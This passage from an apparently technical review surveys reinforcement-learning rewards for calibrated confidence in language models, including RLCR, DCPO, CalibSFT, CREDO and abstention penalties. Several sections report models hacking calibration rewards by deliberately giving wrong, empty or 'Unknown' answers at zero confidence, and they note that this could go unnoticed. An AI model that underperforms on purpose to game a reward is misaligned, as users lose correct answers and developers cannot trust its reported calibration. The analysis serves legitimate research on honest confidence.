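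Their result can be shown on a graph of an honest model's expected score against p. If a model always states the same q, its expected score is a straight line in p that meets the honest curve at p = q. The score is proper exactly when the honest curve is convex (it bends upwards) and each of these lines is a tangent to it, because the tangents to a convex curve never rise above it. For the Brier score, the honest curve is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5.

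### What happens if only calibration earns a reward?

This reward causes a problem because the model can influence p, its chance of being right, as well as q, its stated confidence. With honest confidence, the expected score is highest when p is 0 or 1. Reaching 1 requires being certain of the correct answer, but any model can reach 0 by writing nonsense. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets the maximum score of 0, while a model that honestly reports a 90% chance of being right expects −0.09.

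Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness on HotpotQA and continued its training with the Brier reward alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were perfect. When they applied the reward only to the text in which the model analysed and stated its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%. A reward for calibration alone is therefore dangerous mainly when training can also change the answer.

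Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They also apply the term to abstentions that the checker counts as wrong.

### How does RLCR reward both accuracy and honesty?

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the ordinary correctness reward to the Brier term:

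R = a − (q − a)²

An answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99 if it is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 30% confidence, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09.

Their theorem says that the model maximises its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. The proof needs only the expected reward, which is p plus the expected Brier term from above:

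E(q) = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is largest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the answer most likely to be correct gives the highest expected reward. Misstating the confidence in a less likely answer can't make it score higher, because the second term can only reduce the total.

Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 30% chance of being correct. Stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.49 less, or −0.40. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, and another answer with a 20% chance of being correct earns at most 0.04 on average. Giving the best answer with honest confidence therefore has the highest average reward, though by a small margin.

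Unlike a correctness reward, RLCR gives GRPO a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. If two of those responses state 90% and 20% confidence, their rewards are −0.81 and −0.04, so training favours the less confident one.

A possible drawback of RLCR is that it gives the model a smaller reward for improving on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With a correctness reward, either improvement adds 0.1.

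The theorem describes the best policy, but training may not find it. Also, p is the probability that the checker accepts the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. If a checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that is always right gets the highest expected reward by stating 90% confidence.

### How heavy can the penalty be?

The balance between the two terms matters. If k is the weight on the Brier term, the reward becomes a − k(q − a)². Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, but the expected reward of an honest model is now:

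p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 2, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On the question with a 30% chance of success, this is −0.12, so the model does better by failing on purpose for a reward of 0. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward has a similar effect. The expected reward for an honest model is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative until p reaches about 0.65.

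The table gives the expected reward of an honest attempt. A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every row.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier only | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
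| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

With the doubled Brier penalty, a correct answer at 10% confidence gets a reward of −0.62 and a wrong one gets −0.02, so a model that expects to fail and honestly reports it gets a lower reward when it is right than when it is wrong.

Damani and colleagues state in their abstract that their guarantee holds for any bounded proper score, but it also requires a large enough reward for correctness. The doubled Brier penalty is bounded and proper, yet the guarantee fails for it because the reward for a correct answer is only 1. For the logarithmic score, no fixed correctness reward is large enough at every confidence, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

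In a toy task, Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to do this almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. The −1 answer was easy to find because the prompt mentioned it. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic reward didn't collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

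### Which rewards are safe from hacking?

Tan and colleagues extend the theory to rewards in which the bonus for correctness can depend on confidence. They write f(c) for the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward non-hackable if f rises and g falls with confidence, stating confidence honestly gives the highest expected reward, and an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

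They require the last condition because a model can otherwise earn more by answering badly. Under the doubled Brier penalty, a model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08 if it tries its best and states 40% confidence. If it instead tries on one attempt in eight, writes gibberish on the rest, and always states 5% confidence, it is right 5% of the time. Its stated confidence is still honest, but its expected reward rises to −0.045. Always writing gibberish and stating 0% confidence raises the expected reward to 0.

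Tan and colleagues prove that a reward with smooth f and g satisfies a weak version of these conditions, which allows ties, exactly when:

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

A model that states confidence c receives reward f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected reward can peak at c = p only if p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. At 80% confidence, for instance, a small increase in stated confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the reward for a right one.

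The condition near c = 0 ensures that effort to answer correctly increases the expected reward. When the equation holds, the slope of an honest model's expected reward is f(c) − g(c), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Because f never falls and g never rises as c increases, this difference is smallest near c = 0, so checking it there is enough.

RLCR only just passes, since both rewards approach 0, and it would fail with any weight above 1 on the Brier term. The correctness reward passes only the weak version of the test, because it is the same for every stated confidence, so an honest statement never scores higher.

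### How are calibration rewards related to abstention?

The same theory covers the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers, which is t/(1 − t) for a correctness threshold of t.

Suppose a model states its confidence once, and we use that number to apply their scoring at every threshold t from 0 to 1. At each threshold, we submit the answer if the stated confidence is at least t and abstain otherwise. We then take a weighted average of the scores. Tan and colleagues, building on two papers by Wu and colleagues, prove that every such average is at least weakly non-hackable. They also prove the converse, that every weakly non-hackable reward is such an average plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones.

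RLCR is equivalent to testing a model under every possible penalty at once, with each threshold t weighted by 2(1 − t), so lenient thresholds count for more than strict ones. At each threshold below p, an honest model's expected reward is (p − t)/(1 − t). Multiplying by the weight gives 2(p − t), and integrating from t = 0 to t = p gives p², the same result as before.

Weighting every threshold equally produces a different reward, which is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the RLCR reward at low confidence and the logarithmic score at high confidence.

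### Can a proper reward still favour overconfidence?

All the strictly non-hackable rewards have the same best policy, but they penalize inaccurate confidence differently. Suppose the true chance of being right is 50%. Under RLCR, reporting either 30% or 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the Brier-log hybrid, reporting 30% lowers it by 0.032 and reporting 70% lowers it by 0.055, so a model whose estimate of its chances is uncertain should lean towards the lower number.

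Tan and colleagues arrange such rewards on a scale. The correctness reward, which doesn't penalize any stated confidence, is at the overconfident end. The Overconfidence-k rewards are next, and they penalize overstating confidence less than understating it. RLCR is in the middle. The Underconfidence-k rewards follow, which penalize overstating confidence more than understating it, and the Brier-log hybrid comes after them.

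None of the rewards between the two ends gives a model a reason to exaggerate, though their names might suggest otherwise. For example, with k = 4 and a true chance of 50%, the Overconfidence reward is lower by 0.022 if the model says 70% and by 0.032 if it says 30%, but saying 50% is still best. The differences matter only because real models can't estimate their chances exactly.

In training, the models mostly followed this order. After training on the large maths dataset BigMath, Qwen 2.5 3B was most overconfident with the correctness reward, slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with both RLCR and the Brier-log hybrid. Other models and datasets showed similar trends, except for Qwen 3 4B on the maths dataset DeepMath-103K, where many badly formatted answers affected the results.

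### Do models learn to fail on purpose?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with each reward on several datasets. In their modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two source passages at random from each question, so the model sometimes had to answer without the evidence it needed. The table gives accuracy after training. The scaled logarithmic reward uses a weight of about 0.19 and doesn't allow confidences low enough for hacking to increase the reward.

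| Reward | HotpotQA (modified), easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
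| Correctness + scaled logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 42.6% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |

On modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. The logarithmic reward, which has a higher break-even point, did more damage. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

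This is good evidence that hacking can happen on realistic questions, which Damani and colleagues hadn't found when they rewarded correctness and calibration together. Hacking could also be hard to notice, because a developer who looked only at easy questions would see a modest loss of accuracy, and one who looked only at calibration might see an improvement.

The break-even points don't predict where hacking will occur, though. The doubled Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on hard BigMath problems, even though the model solved only about a third of them. On DeepMath it wiped out accuracy even on easy problems, which the model solved 53% of the time with the correctness reward. A model could solve some problems nearly always and others almost never, so a low average doesn't mean that most questions have a low p. That might explain the BigMath result, but not the collapse on DeepMath.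 Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work.

A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to accuracy under the correctness reward. That is true of most of them, but the Brier-log hybrid lost about 13 percentage points on hard DeepMath problems and 20 on easy ones. One possible reason is its weak incentive to attempt hard problems. At low p, an honest model's expected reward is only about p²/2, half of what it would be under RLCR.

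### Does RLCR still pay for guessing?

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence accurately, but still rewards guessing over abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which is positive whenever p is. An abstention that the checker marks as wrong can receive at most 0. A model that maximized this reward would therefore never abstain. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it would name a date and state a confidence of about 0.3%.

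That is far better than stating the date as a fact, as long as the reader sees the stated confidence. If a person or a program copies only the date, what remains is simply false. A developer could prevent this by hiding every answer whose confidence falls below a chosen cut-off. The cut-off could differ between users who need 75% reliability and those who need 95%, without any retraining, but it would be only as good as the model's calibration.

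Developers could also encourage abstention during training by deliberately choosing a hackable reward. If the Brier term has a weight of k, an honest attempt scores higher on average than abstaining only when p is above 1 − 1/k. Doubling the penalty (k = 2) sets this threshold at 50%, as does subtracting one point for an error in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. But "Unknown" and an invented answer get the same reward if both have a confidence of 0. A model that learns early in training to abstain also gets less practice on the questions it finds hard.

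Tan and colleagues propose another way to set a threshold, by subtracting constants from a non-hackable reward, but their method encourages models to give up far too often. If we apply their formula to RLCR with a threshold of 50%, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0.25, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right gets only 0.04.

Unanswerable questions raise a further problem, which Tan and colleagues leave open. A model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could guess with a confidence near 0. Under RLCR, the first response gets a higher reward only if the checker marks it correct, in which case it gets the full reward of 1. If the checker accepts only a definite answer, the model does best by guessing and saying that the guess is probably wrong.

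## How well do calibration rewards work in experiments?

In theory, a model that maximizes the RLCR reward gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the probability that it is correct. Researchers have tested how close training gets to this with RLCR and several successors, using open models that mostly have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with training on correctness alone, these methods nearly always made stated confidence more accurate, but RLCR usually made the answers somewhat less accurate. Stated confidence was still much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones.

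### Training confidence without rewarding accuracy

Two earlier methods rewarded only the stated confidence. SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the Brier score, and Rewarding Doubt (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic score with its extreme values cut off. Damani and colleagues built their own version for a reasoning model because, they note, both earlier teams tested their methods only on tasks without extended reasoning.

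Accuracy fell except when this reward couldn't change the answers. In that version, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 and AUROC was 0.53, so the model's confidence was about right on average but almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Rewarding Doubt did better in a later test. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, took a Qwen3-8B model already trained for correctness on maths and used Rewarding Doubt to train only its confidence. On maths, the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.17, compared with an ECE of 0.32 after correctness training alone. On eight sets of general questions, its ECE was 0.24, better than RLCR's 0.31.

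### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 32 responses per question. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The main run used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, the team had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so low confidence was often justified.

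The table compares the result with the base model, with RLVR, and with four other ways of getting a confidence for the RLVR model's answers. The last three columns are averages over six tests that the models hadn't trained on: two of trivia and obscure facts, two of maths, one of common sense and one of graduate-level science.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
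|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, classifier (cross-entropy loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, classifier (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
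| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model scored as if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. It got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its ECE was 0.37, the value that constant 100% confidence would give. Its AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this, because giving every answer the same confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

On HotpotQA, the training dataset, RLVR lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points, although the paper's abstract says that ordinary RL hurts calibration. ECE got worse only on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed. Training on maths produced the same pattern. In two further models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, out-of-domain ECE stayed at 0.48 in one and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 in the other. These models were badly overconfident after RLVR, but most of that overconfidence was there before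 it.

RLCR almost eliminated Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points. It did nearly as well with OLMo-2, where ECE was 0.09 compared with 0.38 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

An average ECE of 0.21 on the other tests is still a large error. Results on a single test can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, every method was about 90% accurate, so RLVR appeared well calibrated because it usually produced confidence levels of 85% to 100%. Those levels would have been far too high on a harder test.

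### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

The comparison with RLVR isn't entirely fair, because only the RLCR model was trained to analyse its uncertainty. The researchers therefore gave the RLVR model the same prompt and, separately, prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis.

| Model and prompt | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other tests | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
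| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the gain came from the reward. The analysis helped both models a little but more than doubled the length of their responses, so a developer could reasonably leave it out.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a stronger alternative, a separate 7B classifier trained to read each RLVR response and predict whether the answer was correct. After training on maths, this classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 on maths tests and separated right from wrong answers better (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67), but it was weaker on unfamiliar material. Lee and Lee (2026) found the same with Qwen3-8B in *RL-ARC*, where an external estimator's AUROC dropped from 0.83 on maths to 0.57 on other subjects, while RLCR's dropped from 0.76 to 0.66. A classifier might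 work well for a developer who knows exactly what users will ask, though it requires running a second model.

On maths, the RLCR model's analyses were often generic and had little to do with the steps of the solution. To improve them, the team first fine-tuned the base model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

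The team first suspected that the model had lost knowledge. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, so most of the apparent loss came from a formatting habit learned in maths training.

### Using confidence to choose between answers

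Sampling several responses and taking the most frequent answer is a common way to improve accuracy. If confidence is calibrated, each response can instead count in proportion to its confidence. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" three times with 30% confidence each, and "Paris" twice with 90% and 80% confidence. Lyon wins an ordinary vote by three to two, but Paris wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.9.

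In tests by Damani and colleagues, the weighted vote was more accurate than an ordinary vote, the single most confident response, or a vote weighted by the model's token probabilities. They also averaged the confidences from several sampled analyses of the same answer. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the confidences were usually similar.

Another option is to train the model to give a probability for every plausible answer, such as 60% for Paris and 30% for Lyon. The Brier score would then add up the squared errors for all the answers. Readers would learn what else might be true, which they can't learn from a single confidence. Damani and colleagues agree that this is sometimes more useful but consider it generally impractical when there are very many possible answers, and they trained their model to give one answer with one confidence.

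### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

In their original experiments, Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues disagree, and claim that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the model's parameters in opposing directions. Four teams have since run RLCR as a baseline for their own methods. The table covers tests in the subject used for training. The two RLCR figures for code from Ma and colleagues are averages of their three tests.

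| Team and test | Model | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues, code | Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 48.2% | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
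| Fan and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee, maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, maths | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, maths | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR lowered ECE in all nine comparisons and lowered accuracy in eight. The median accuracy loss was about 2 points, and the worst was 7.4. Teams promoting a new method have little reason to tune a rival carefully, so these losses may be somewhat inflated, but a small loss seems normal.

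This is consistent with RLCR's theorem, which shows only that the best possible policy loses no accuracy. Training may stop well short of that policy, and the reward affects how quickly the model improves. RLCR could slow improvement because it gives the model a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. If every response to a question states the same confidence q, the reward for a correct answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas with a correctness reward it is always 1.

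On hard questions, differences in stated confidence can also obscure differences in correctness in the reward. Suppose one response is correct at 10% confidence, one is wrong at 5% and one is wrong at 30%. Their rewards are 0.19, about 0 and −0.09. The gap between the two wrong responses is almost half the gap between the correct response and the better-scoring wrong one. GRPO therefore also reinforces the second response's reasoning relative to the third's, which may have been just as good.

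Ma and colleagues' results roughly fit this explanation. RLCR lost accuracy on their two hardest tests, AIME 2024 (32.8% compared with 40.0%) and AIME 2025 (24.1% compared with 28.3%), and gained 1.6 to 3 percentage points on the three easier ones. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem counts for more than 3 percentage points.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing as an explanation. They prove that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often correct. The calibration goal in the proof compares the model's average confidence on a question with its average accuracy. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer confident responses, but those tend to be the correct ones.

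But RLCR scores each response against its own result. If correct responses state 95% confidence and wrong ones state 85%, their rewards are about 1.00 and −0.72, so adding the Brier term favors the correct responses more strongly than the correctness reward alone. The proof therefore doesn't show that RLCR has this conflict. Under RLCR, the problem is more likely to arise when confidence is low.

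### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that makes sense under either explanation, called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration, so a poorly calibrated confidence doesn't reduce the reward for good reasoning.

DCPO also changes the confidence target. A single result of 1 or 0 is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, so DCPO averages it with the accuracy of the whole group of responses. If four of eight responses are correct and the two values have equal weight, the target is 75% for a correct response and 25% for a wrong one.

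On five maths tests, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The correctness-only model had an accuracy of 57.4% when the prompt asked for a confidence and 60.4% when it didn't, so the request alone lowered accuracy by 3 points. Much of DCPO's lead over RLCR may therefore come from avoiding the distraction of stating a confidence. Recombining DCPO's separate rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258, which is better evidence that the separation matters.

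One weakness of DCPO is that it penalizes the absolute distance from the target rather than the squared distance. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and can't tell its good responses from its bad ones. With equal weights, the targets are 80% for correct responses and 30% for wrong ones, and the model gets the most reward by always stating 80% confidence. The team's theorem about honest confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover this reward.

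Other teams didn't consistently reproduce DCPO's advantage. Fan and colleagues found DCPO 4 points more accurate than RLCR on maths, but its ECE was 0.217, worse than RLCR's 0.159 and slightly worse than the correctness-only model's 0.199. Wang and colleagues found that DCPO had a better ECE than RLCR but slightly lower accuracy.

### Models that hardly ever state low confidence

Wang and colleagues identify a different obstacle, which exists before reinforcement learning starts. They sampled ten responses per maths question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Wrong answers were given with the same few high confidence levels as correct ones.

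Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and states 95% confidence in 99% of its responses and 30% in the remaining 1%. Stating 30% has a better expected Brier reward, −0.21 compared with −0.63. But the gradient on the logit for 30% is the probability of stating it times its advantage over the average reward, which is 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large.

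The team saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept using few distinct confidence values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths tests than on the easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This could also be why RLCR improved Qwen3-8B so much less than Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, though nobody has tested that directly.

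Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning to teach it to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%.

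Without balanced sampling, 61% of the confidence targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solves many of the questions either every time or never. The team therefore samples an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns what confidence to state from every response, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without CalibSFT, then with it. Each figure is an average over eight tests.

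| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.17 |

Two other methods in the study improved in the same way. The gains on general questions are the most useful, because the fine-tuning used only maths. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning wasn't enough, since AUROC on general questions fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Unlike the warm-up that Damani and colleagues tried, CalibSFT didn't harm accuracy on other subjects, though one warm-up taught the model to write better analyses and the other taught it to use more numbers.

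Some of the benefit depends on a fine enough confidence scale. CalibSFT lowered ECE on maths from 0.18 to 0.16 when the model's only options were "low", "medium" and "high", and from 0.14 to 0.09 when they were percentages in one-point steps.

### Noise from writing the confidence as text

Fan and colleagues also found that confidence clustered on a few values, but they attribute this to sampling the number as text. If a model's best estimate is 80% and it writes 60% half the time and 100% the other half, its reports are right on average, but each is off by 20 points. This adds 0.04, the variance of the reports, to the expected Brier score. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in a given situation, but in practice models then use the same few numbers for correct and incorrect answers.

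The team's method, CREDO, never samples a number. It reserves two special tokens, H and L, and takes the confidence from the probabilities that the model gives them at the end of its response:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

Because c is a smooth function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can adjust it directly towards a target, without sampling values and rewarding the good ones. The target is a mix of individual and group accuracy, as in DCPO. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose result differs most from the model's confidence, on the theory that the model learns more from them.

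In a simpler test, the same team measured how much of the problem is sampling noise. Without retraining, they took models trained by the older methods and replaced each sampled confidence number with the average implied by the model's probabilities for the digits. On maths, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model from 0.775 to 0.864, above the 0.831 that RLCR got from its written numbers. ECE hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. The correctness-only model could therefore already rank its answers quite well, but much of that ability was hidden when it wrote down a single number. Its numbers were still far too high, and correcting them took training.

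CREDO did better than the older methods on both counts. In a test where models trained on code answered maths problems, its ECE was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR, 0.205 for DCPO and 0.335 for the correctness-only model. If a user kept only the most confident half of the answers in each subject, these would be the accuracies:

| Method | Maths | Code | Distinct cut-offs available on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
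| Base model | 71.2% | 57.2% | 34 |
| Correctness reward | 92.7% | 79.7% | 21 |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 80.9% | 15 |
| DCPO | 95.8% | 86.3% | 22 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 88.5% | 372 |

The last column matters for choosing a precise cut-off. On code, half of DCPO's answers had its highest confidence value, so no cut-off could select just the best tenth. CREDO's drawback is that its confidence doesn't appear in the text, so users need access to the model's token probabilities or a system that displays c for them.

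### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR then encourages it to be confident. Lee and Lee ask the model for two numbers, its confidence in the answer, c, and its confidence in the reasoning, r. RL-ARC starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty:

- if the answer is correct, a weight times (c − r)²
- if the answer is wrong, another weight times r²

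The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has low confidence in the reasoning behind it, and the second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost relative to RLVR. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 56.5% accurate on maths, compared with 56.9% for RLVR and 54.8% for RLCR. Its ECE was 0.18 on maths and 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. The improvement on other subjects was larger with the distilled Llama model, where ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

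It is less clear that assessing the reasoning produced this improvement. Training never checks whether the reasoning is sound, so both numbers depend on the final result. When Lee and Lee used only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE on other subjects was 0.15, slightly better than with both penalties. With only the penalty on correct answers, it was 0.21, no better than RLCR. The penalty on wrong answers doesn't contain c, so it must have improved c indirectly. Perhaps a model that learns to write lower numbers for its reasoning also writes lower numbers for its answers.

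Together, the two penalties also reward a model for understating its confidence. If both weights are 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the most reward on average by stating 40%. Understating may help on unfamiliar questions, where most models are overconfident, but it means losing RLCR's guarantee that accurate confidence earns the most reward on average.

### How far do the results reach?

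Nearly every team found that its own method worked best, and the rankings of the older methods changed from one study to the next. Differences of a few hundredths in ECE between RLCR's successors therefore mean little. The evidence that RLCR improves on training with correctness rewards alone is much stronger, because five teams found this improvement, across several models and subjects.

Most of the evidence comes from small models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Fan and colleagues tested CREDO at three sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that its calibration advantage grew with model size. This is encouraging, but the leading commercial models are far larger and go through many more kinds of training. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models may be more likely to exploit a reward based only on calibration.

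The tests also use short answers that a program can grade. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the reference string exactly, so a correct answer worded differently could count as an error. For maths, the team kept only problems with numerical answers to reduce such grading mistakes. For trivia, they used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the answers.

Long answers are harder, because one confidence score can't describe a biography in which 28 claims are true and two are false. The model would have to give a confidence for each claim, and a grader would have to check each claim during training. CREDO could be easier to adapt than the other methods, since the target it adjusts confidence towards can be a partial score, not just 0 or 1. Fan and colleagues name open-ended tasks as their next step.

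## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

Models trained with RLCR and its successors still give an answer when their stated confidence is close to 0. Another approach is to train the model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same scoring for tests. In both cases, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the answer's probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L).

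In several experiments, this reward sharply reduced errors but also moderately reduced the number of correct answers. Some models learned to abstain far too often, and the first attempts to make a single model respond to different penalties mostly failed.

### How does the three-valued reward change an update?

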